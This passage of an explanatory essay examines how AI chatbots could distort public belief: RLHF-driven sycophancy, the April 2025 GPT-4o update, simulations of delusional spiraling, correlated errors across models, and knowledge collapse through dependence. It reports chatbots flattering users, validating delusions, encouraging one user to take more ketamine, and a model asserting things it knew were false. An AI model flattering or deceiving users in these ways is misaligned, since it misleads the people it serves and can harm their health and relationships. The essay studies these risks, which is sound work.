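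People might also stop listening to arguments from anyone they don't know. So far, researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but that could change as people gain experience with such messages. Ignoring strangers would protect people from swarms and hostile chatbots, but it would also make them harder to reach with a true warning. Some propagandists would be satisfied with that result. As Schroeder and colleagues note, a campaign can cause confusion even when the public discovers it.

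For these reasons, a campaign by outsiders seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe on this scale by itself, though a much smaller effect could decide a close election or worsen a local outbreak. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a misleading chatbot, unlike an outside campaign, would not have to win their attention first. A company could deliberately steer its chatbot to mislead people, but a chatbot could also mislead them by agreeing with what they already believe.

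## Flattering AI and the confirmation of false beliefs

A sycophantic chatbot may assure one user that a vaccine is safe and another that it is dangerous, because that is what each already believed. A propagandist, by contrast, wants everyone to believe the same thing.

### Why chatbots flatter

Much of this tendency comes from a training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a chatbot and pick the one they think is better. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. But people like agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates.

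Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 55% of the time. A chatbot that only tried to get the best rating would flatter every time, not 55% of the time. Developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

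e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the gap between the two predicted ratings and a smaller β means a looser limit. A 55% preference gives a Δ of about 0.2. If β is 0.1, a model that used to flatter half the time ends up doing so about 88% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can fix sycophancy within RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more ratings won't help, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training so that it can't increase agreement with the user but otherwise produces a model as close as possible to the one normal training would produce.

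### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks these changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the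 update based on the users' reaction.

OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, but the change was sudden and easy to notice. If a model became slightly more flattering with every update, satisfaction ratings might rise and nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. On Anthropic's own tests of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, its late-2025 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved markedly on Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more of its replies were too discouraging or moralising. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false, if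 it judged them fairly harmless. These results only compare one company's models, so they don't show how often a current chatbot confirms a false belief in ordinary use.

### How often models side with their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice and looked at replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned to do. People approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%. (The paper describes this as "48% more", but its chart shows differences from the 39% baseline, so the figure appears to be in percentage points.)

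They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human commenter explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a signature.

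Reddit users are an imperfect standard of good behaviour, though Cheng and colleagues found similar results with other judges. A bigger limitation is that several of the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

### What flattery does to people

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot.

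| Experiment | Change in how right people felt | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether people thought an AI or a human wrote the reply | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed with a chatbot | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

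Cheng and colleagues released the first version of the study in 2025, and it reached similar conclusions from two experiments. Neither version includes a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Criticism may therefore explain some of the difference, by making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after one exchange, and those intentions may fade, as the effects of AI persuasion do.

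Another experiment, by Hall and Hart (2026), did include an ordinary chatbot. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with either a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the agreeable one more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and explained their thinking in more depth. The default model had much the same effects as the agreeable one. The article also mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling the model not to simply agree reduced replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. So flattery may be fairly easy to reduce, but companies have a commercial reason to keep some of it.

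### How a rational person could spiral into a false belief

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons well. They simulated a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe (they are, in the simulation) and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

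1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two headlines at random.
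4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks a true headline at random.

Each headline suggesting danger multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An undecided user therefore becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after hearing 12 more headlines for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues found that this almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of all conversations when π was 1, because the user then heard only their own early guesses repeated back. Even a π of 0.1 made a significant difference.

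Restricting the chatbot to true statements helps, but it can still choose which truths to report. At least one of the two headlines suggests danger in 64% of rounds, so a fully sycophantic chatbot can usually support a user's fear truthfully. It can support a correct opinion in 84% of rounds, which favors the correct view. But these figures imply that once the user is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply will on average push them further from the truth. An unlucky run of early headlines can take them past that point.

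Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. This user spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Heavier flattery was easier to detect. A chatbot that selected true facts deceived this user more often than one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence.

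The title's claim about ideal reasoners needs some qualification, because the user who spirals half the time reasons correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. If the user starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. The model therefore gives a strong reason to warn users, but real people may not use the warning as well as an ideal reasoner would. Torres kept spiralling after he came to suspect flattery. Even a small rate would affect many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

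Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, added a friend who talks to the user afterwards and takes the user's claims at face value. After ten rounds, the friend's belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower if the user had talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot rather than an impartial one. Users who knew about sycophancy almost never became deluded, but they passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as users who didn't know. Konigsberg attributes this to their moderate views, which sound reasonable and so give the friend no reason to discount them.

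But the friend in this model never discounts what anyone says. A more likely explanation is that a wary user learns little from a chatbot they can't trust, and so has less truth to pass on than someone who talked to an impartial chatbot. This would reduce shared knowledge without spreading a delusion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the distortion by about 85%, and when the user was also wary, Konigsberg could detect no effect.

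### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A severe potential for "reality distortion" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test with only four levels.

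About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Separately, 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The most common mechanism was flattering confirmation of what the user already believed, and fabrication was rare. This resembles Chandra and colleagues' truthful but selective chatbot more than their chatbot that invents evidence.

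If a billion people each had one such conversation with a chatbot a day, these rates would mean 760,000 severe cases and 480,000 adopted beliefs daily. But the rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If everyone were equally at risk, about 24% of users would have at least one severe conversation in a year. If all the severe cases involved the same 0.1% of users, a million people would have one on most days and everyone else would have none. A society might cope much better with the second situation, though it would be terrible for those people. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so we can't tell from their data which situation is closer to the truth.

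The true rate of adopted beliefs could be higher, because people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot. It could also differ for other companies' models. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps partly because different people were leaving ratings. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more positively than average. However, when the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among Claude's replies to 360 test prompts, the share of harmful replies didn't change much. Training on preferences doesn't always make this kind of problem worse, but it may not fix it.

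### From one user to a society

Chatbots that privately confirm each user's beliefs could fragment public opinion. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who began with identical beliefs and talked to the same chatbot often became certain of opposite answers. But those users had no other source of information, whereas real people also have doctors, friends and newspapers. In the Claude conversations, the most common distortions were about other people's thoughts or feelings, and these need not affect politics or public health. So far, the evidence that flattery fragments a whole society comes from simulations.

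Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out. Two equally deluded groups of voters on opposite sides might leave an election result unchanged. In a pandemic, though, one person's excessive faith in a vaccine does not make up for another's refusal to take it. Errors also cancel only if people start out fairly evenly divided. If most lean towards the same false belief, flattery makes that majority more certain. None of these studies measured whether errors cancel in a real population.

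A slower danger is that people could stop experiencing disagreement. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that constant validation could teach people to see disagreement as a lack of care, but they offer no data. Some indirect evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and that people wanted to return to the AI that flattered them. It would take a study lasting months or years to find out whether people become worse at tolerating criticism from one another.

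Flattering AI could contribute to mass death by failing to correct false beliefs that an accurate AI would have corrected. Suppose that in a pandemic, refusing a vaccine raises a person's risk of dying by one percentage point, and 800 million people who lean against the vaccine ask a chatbot about it. If an accurate chatbot would persuade one in eight of them to take it and a flattering one would persuade nobody, flattery would lead to 100 million more refusals and about a million more deaths.

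This is probably too pessimistic for today's models. Cheng and colleagues measured approval of people's behaviour, and a chatbot that excuses a user's rudeness may still give accurate advice about vaccines. The danger would be greater if the user were a head of government or a military commander. Among the general public, flattery at least tends to preserve differences of opinion, but widespread use of the same few models could also make people's opinions more alike.

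## Homogenised opinion and shared errors

When many people get their answers from the same few AI models, they may pick up the same mistakes. A group can then become worse at finding the truth even though its members are, on average, better informed.

### Why independent judgement protects a group

The French mathematician Condorcet explained the value of independent judgement in 1785. His *jury theorem* applies to a vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

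If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose 60 of them copy an AI that is right 80% of the time. Average individual accuracy rises to about 72%, but the copiers always form a majority, so the group is wrong whenever the AI is, and the group's failure rate rises from about 2% to 20%. Even with only 20 copiers, the majority would be right just 87% of the time or so, because the other 81 voters would have to overcome a block of 20 wrong votes whenever the AI made a mistake.

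Copying helps if the AI is more accurate than the independent majority, which here means more than 98%. This threshold is lower if people know less. If each voter were right only 52% of the time, the independent majority would be right about 66% of the time, and the group would do better to follow the AI. Real voters are also never fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to one another may still have seen the same misleading evidence, and a bigger crowd doesn't fix that. The threshold for most real groups is therefore below 98%.

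Shared errors can also make a catastrophe more likely without making the average number of errors higher. Imagine 1,000 hospitals treating a new disease, each with a 1% chance of choosing a drug that makes patients worse. If they choose independently, about ten will get it wrong, and doctors can see that more patients die there than elsewhere. If they all follow one AI with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 1% chance that every hospital gets it wrong. The average number of mistaken hospitals is the same, but a shared error could do a hundred times more harm. It would also be harder to notice, because no hospital would be using a different drug for comparison. The Western Cape's defiance of South Africa's national HIV policy gave researchers this kind of comparison.

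### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models would solve the problem if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. That could explain some of the similarity, but a second model would still fail to catch the first one's mistake whenever it made the same one.

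Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes they were worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more models with equally similar errors could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member alone managed 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

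Human judgements of the same sentences were worth 5.8 independent votes. This comparison probably favours people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake shared by most people would not count as a mistake. The problem also occurs beyond ambiguous sentences. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

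### Whether models have the same ideas

Similarity is harder to measure when questions have no single right answer, as many do. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They compared answers using software that gives higher scores to texts closer in meaning. Average scores for different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

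Much of this similarity may arise simply because the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to one request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even if they express different ideas. They still found more similarity than this would explain, but much less than the original comparison suggested. They also noted that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just reflect human habits. Testing this would require human answers, which they tried to collect on a small scale, but they suspected that most of the answers they received came from AI.

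Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, avoided that difficulty by using published human essays. They compared 1,039 contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others discussed religious purification or differences between cultures.

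The newspaper invited its contributors, and its editors may well have looked for people who would disagree, so ordinary writers might be less varied. The models also did better when asked for a wide range of essays. A typical model then produced about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five together produced 74%. Together they found nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only about two thirds of those that one person had made. A rare argument can expose a common mistake, so missing some of them could be a serious loss even if the models' usual arguments are good.

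### Whether people who use AI become more alike

AI assistance seems to make people's ideas more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from studies with 1,017 participants and found that the ideas of people who worked with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). That is a large effect, but it is based on only six results. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small reduction in diversity outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

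AI can also change what a text says. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to an AI model. Those who used it heavily wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. A second test avoided this problem by having three models edit 86 student essays from 2021. The models' edits changed the essays in similar ways, while the students' own revisions varied much more. One model, asked only to correct grammar, reversed a statement that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks.

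Zhivar Sourati and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from more than 880,000 texts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. But a small change in meaning could matter a great deal in one essay and barely affect an average over so many texts.

Similar writing need not mean similar opinions. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which a deliberately biased autocomplete tool moved users' attitudes towards its position. But *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no convergence when 4,088 Americans discussed policy with one of six ordinary chatbots. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the six models had similar effects.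 Yet the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale, not clearly different from the change among people who talked to a chatbot about travel. This is probably the best evidence here about everyday use. It suggests that a single conversation does not make people think alike, but it can't show what years of conversations would do.

### When models learn from text that models influenced

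Repeated use could have larger effects because people learn from models, and developers train later models on what people write. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wholly or partly generated about 9% of US news articles. Abdulhai and colleagues cite another estimate, that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. The AI-written reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and important. If such reviews influence which papers get published, they also influence what later researchers read and what later models are trained on.

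One early worry was *model collapse*, in which models trained on text from earlier models get worse (Shumailov et al., 2024). Rare material is especially likely to be lost. Suppose 1% of a model's texts express some unusual view, and a developer trains the next model on only 100 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 expresses the view, in which case the new model could not learn it. Real training sets are vastly larger, and developers can keep older human writing in them, so a view would have to be extremely rare to disappear this way. Leading models have continued to improve since 2024, which is evidence against a general collapse, but rare views could still become less common without any obvious fall in quality.

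Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider a loop that runs through people's beliefs. In their mathematical model, people try to estimate some quantity from their own observations and from an AI, which in turn learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains that person's earlier opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass this confidence back to the AI. The group never settles on the truth if

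number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Trust here means the weight one side gives to the other's stated confidence. With 100 people, weights just above 10% are enough to cross the threshold. Old errors fade below the threshold as new observations arrive, but above it repeated opinions grow faster than new evidence.

The result depends on nobody noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a billion users would not automatically exceed the threshold. Fact-checking and abilities that AI gains without copying people could also break the loop.

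They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four political and social questions, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. However, a single small AI model played all the people and the authority, and that alone might produce agreement. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the world.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They tracked the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts. But over the whole period, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically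 significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. People may also write about fewer concepts without believing anything false, so this is weak evidence for lock-in.

### How AI could both narrow opinion and split it

Yang and colleagues argue that feedback loops already make ideas more uniform and might later fragment them. Both can happen because a society can have fewer opinions that lie further apart. For example, 100 people might start with 20 different proposals for reducing traffic. After a year of consulting chatbots, half might want to ban cars from the city and half might want to abolish every restriction on them. There would be only two proposals left, and compromise would be harder. Flattering chatbots could have this effect if they used the same few stock arguments to support whatever each user leaned towards.

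Personalised models wouldn't necessarily help. Qiu and colleagues think such models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, in which each user's beliefs could still become fixed. Separate groups might make different mistakes, but they would benefit only if they listened to one another.

AI can also help people reach agreement through discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought the most extreme opinions in a group closer together, and the effect was largest when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI.

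### When agreement is a benefit

Uniform opinion is not a problem in itself. Many South Africans would have lived longer if President Thabo Mbeki had accepted the scientific consensus on HIV. An AI that gave everyone accurate medical advice would make people's beliefs more alike and save lives.

Widespread agreement is a concern when people would still agree even if their source were wrong. Ten newspapers that reprint one laboratory's press release about a drug will agree whether or not the drug works, but two laboratories that test it separately may not. Discussion also makes opinions more alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that it can give each person more sources to draw on. Someone who replaces several sources with one AI has fewer to draw on.

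The two kinds of agreement are often hard to tell apart from the outside. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter of their own ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, while others may have been rejected everywhere because the models shared a mistake. To tell which were which, someone would have to assess the rejected applicants without using the models.

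People do not copy AI automatically. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. People might defer more on questions they can't check by looking, such as whether a drug is safe.

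A group can keep much of the benefit of independence by recording its members' judgements before anyone consults the AI. It can then count the AI as one more voter with extra weight. For the 101 voters in the earlier example, the most accurate rule would give the AI about 3.4 votes if its errors were independent of theirs, compared with the 60 it had when 60 people copied it.

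## Dependence on AI answers and the loss of human knowledge

Recording people's own judgements before they consult an AI helps only if they can still form good ones. Someone who has relied on AI for years may have lost the skill, or may never have learned it.

Handing work to a machine is often harmless when people can still check the result. A shopkeeper who multiplies 23 by 19 on a calculator knows that the answer should be a little over 400, so she notices if she presses a wrong key and sees 4,370. But a pharmacist who lets software calculate children's doses, and no longer knows what a normal dose looks like, might hand over a tenfold overdose without noticing.

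Nobody can check everything they rely on. Few airline passengers could inspect an engine, but they are safe because other people can. Dependence on AI therefore endangers a whole society mainly when experts too lose the ability to check its answers, or when nobody trains new experts.

### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a special case of cognitive offloading in which people hand over the forming, keeping or revising of a belief. They give three conditions:

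1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and guides the person in other situations.

They first require all three, but later say that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief has become stable. They contrast this with *delegation*, in which the AI gathers arguments but the person still decides what to believe.

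In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, an upmarket chain, and the newcomer shops there for months before a friend mentions that ALDI is cheaper. All three conditions hold, but the newcomer could have compared prices in an afternoon. In another example, someone asks for help wording a message about a partner's behaviour, and the chatbot adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument and goes on believing that the partner doesn't respect them. This mistake is harder to correct because the chatbot had only the user's account, and the argument may make the partner behave worse, which would seem to confirm the user's belief.

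The definition identifies beliefs that come from AI, but it doesn't separate harmless dependence from dangerous dependence. It also misses people who lose a skill without adopting any new belief. A more useful test is whether anyone could discover that the AI was wrong in time to limit the harm.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that the more reliable an AI's answers are, the less reason people have to learn why they are true. This is a reason to expect something like the dependent society described earlier.

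### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), three MIT researchers show mathematically how a community could lose its shared knowledge even if AI gives excellent advice and everyone acts sensibly. The argument has six steps:

1. Good decisions need both *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. The model treats the second kind as worthless without the first.
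2. General knowledge goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear, so people have to keep renewing it.
3. The same effort produces both kinds. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own program and also learns something that could help others. Her reward comes almost entirely from the repair, so she ignores the benefit to others when she decides how hard to work.
4. The community pools what people learn, and the next generation inherits it.
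5. AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations. Since this was their main reason for making an effort, they make less.
6. General knowledge shrinks. Context-specific knowledge is then less useful, so people have even less reason to learn.

If *K* is the precision of general knowledge, *N* is what people add in one period and *D* is how much the world changes, then

1 / next period's K = 1 / (K + N) + D

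Suppose *D* is 0.1. If *N* stays at 10, *K* settles at a level that gives people about a 99% chance of being right about a general question. The chance is still 90% if *N* falls to 1, and 67% if it falls to 0.1. A community could therefore lose nine tenths of its contributions and still be right most of the time. Knowledge would vanish only if the feedback in step 6 drove contributions almost to zero.

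Acemoglu and colleagues find that a self-sustaining collapse is possible only if people's effort to learn responds very strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. This means that halving the reward would reduce effort by about 94% or more. In such a community, general knowledge eventually vanishes if the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold, however much knowledge the community starts with. Below that threshold, general knowledge survives only if the community starts with enough of it. If effort is less responsive, better AI still erodes general knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

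People can end up worse off as AI improves because they need both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a doctor has a 90% chance of being right about the disease and a 60% chance of being right about the patient. Treatment succeeds only if both are right, so it works 54% of the time. AI advice raises the chance of being right about the patient to 95%, and treatment now works about 86% of the time. But if doctors stop learning and their chance of being right about the disease eventually falls to 50%, treatment works only about 48% of the time, less often than before AI. In the model, once the AI is accurate enough, the effort doctors save can't make up for this loss. One doctor can't prevent it by studying harder, because a single person adds almost nothing to shared knowledge.

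In the model, having more people share what they learn always helps, because the same effort then adds more to general knowledge, which makes learning more worthwhile. But the benefit diminishes quickly. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises the collapse threshold by about as much as the previous one did.

### Assumptions behind the collapse

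The required elasticity seems high for many kinds of learning. Medical students have to pass exams however good the AI is, and some people learn because they enjoy it. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, says that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

The model also leaves out paid research, which is probably its most important omission. In it, everyone contributes to general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, whereas real universities and companies pay people to produce it. Paid research could still decline if voters or shareholders decided that AI had made it unnecessary, but that would be a different route to collapse from the one the model describes.

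In the basic version, AI doesn't contribute any general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this by adding a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge to *N*, so general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. In the earlier example, an AI that added 1 per period would keep people's chance of being right at 90% or more even if they contributed nothing. More accurate personal advice would still reduce human learning, and total knowledge would fall with it unless AI-made knowledge grew enough to compensate.

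They thought AI was most likely to add real knowledge where a computer can check its work, as in games and formal proofs. The Riemann proof described earlier, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified nine months later, supports this view. A collapse of this kind now seems unlikely in mathematics. How far the model applies to medicine will depend partly on how much of the testing of new treatments AI can eventually do.

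Acemoglu and colleagues also consider making AI advice deliberately less accurate, if necessary after a temporary ban that gives people time to rebuild general knowledge. This follows from their model, but unlike better pooling, it would give patients worse advice now to prevent a collapse that might never happen.

### The decline of public knowledge sites

Some evidence for step 5 comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and others as strong evidence that activity there fell because people took their questions to AI instead. They also cite a 2025 study that found people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. An answer given in a private chat usually helps only one person, instead of the thousands who might later have read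 it on a public site.

However, fewer posts need not mean less knowledge. If the missing questions were mostly ones that somebody had already answered, little is lost. The loss would be more serious if experienced programmers stopped writing up new problems, because later programmers could not find the solutions and developers could not train later AI models on them. Researchers could tell the difference by measuring how long it takes, after a new version of some software comes out, for correct solutions to its common problems to become public. If this takes longer than it used to, the decline is doing damage.

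### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths, then used it on some days and not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

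But at about the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study almost doubled. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't rule out other differences between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to explain if doctors had really lost skill.

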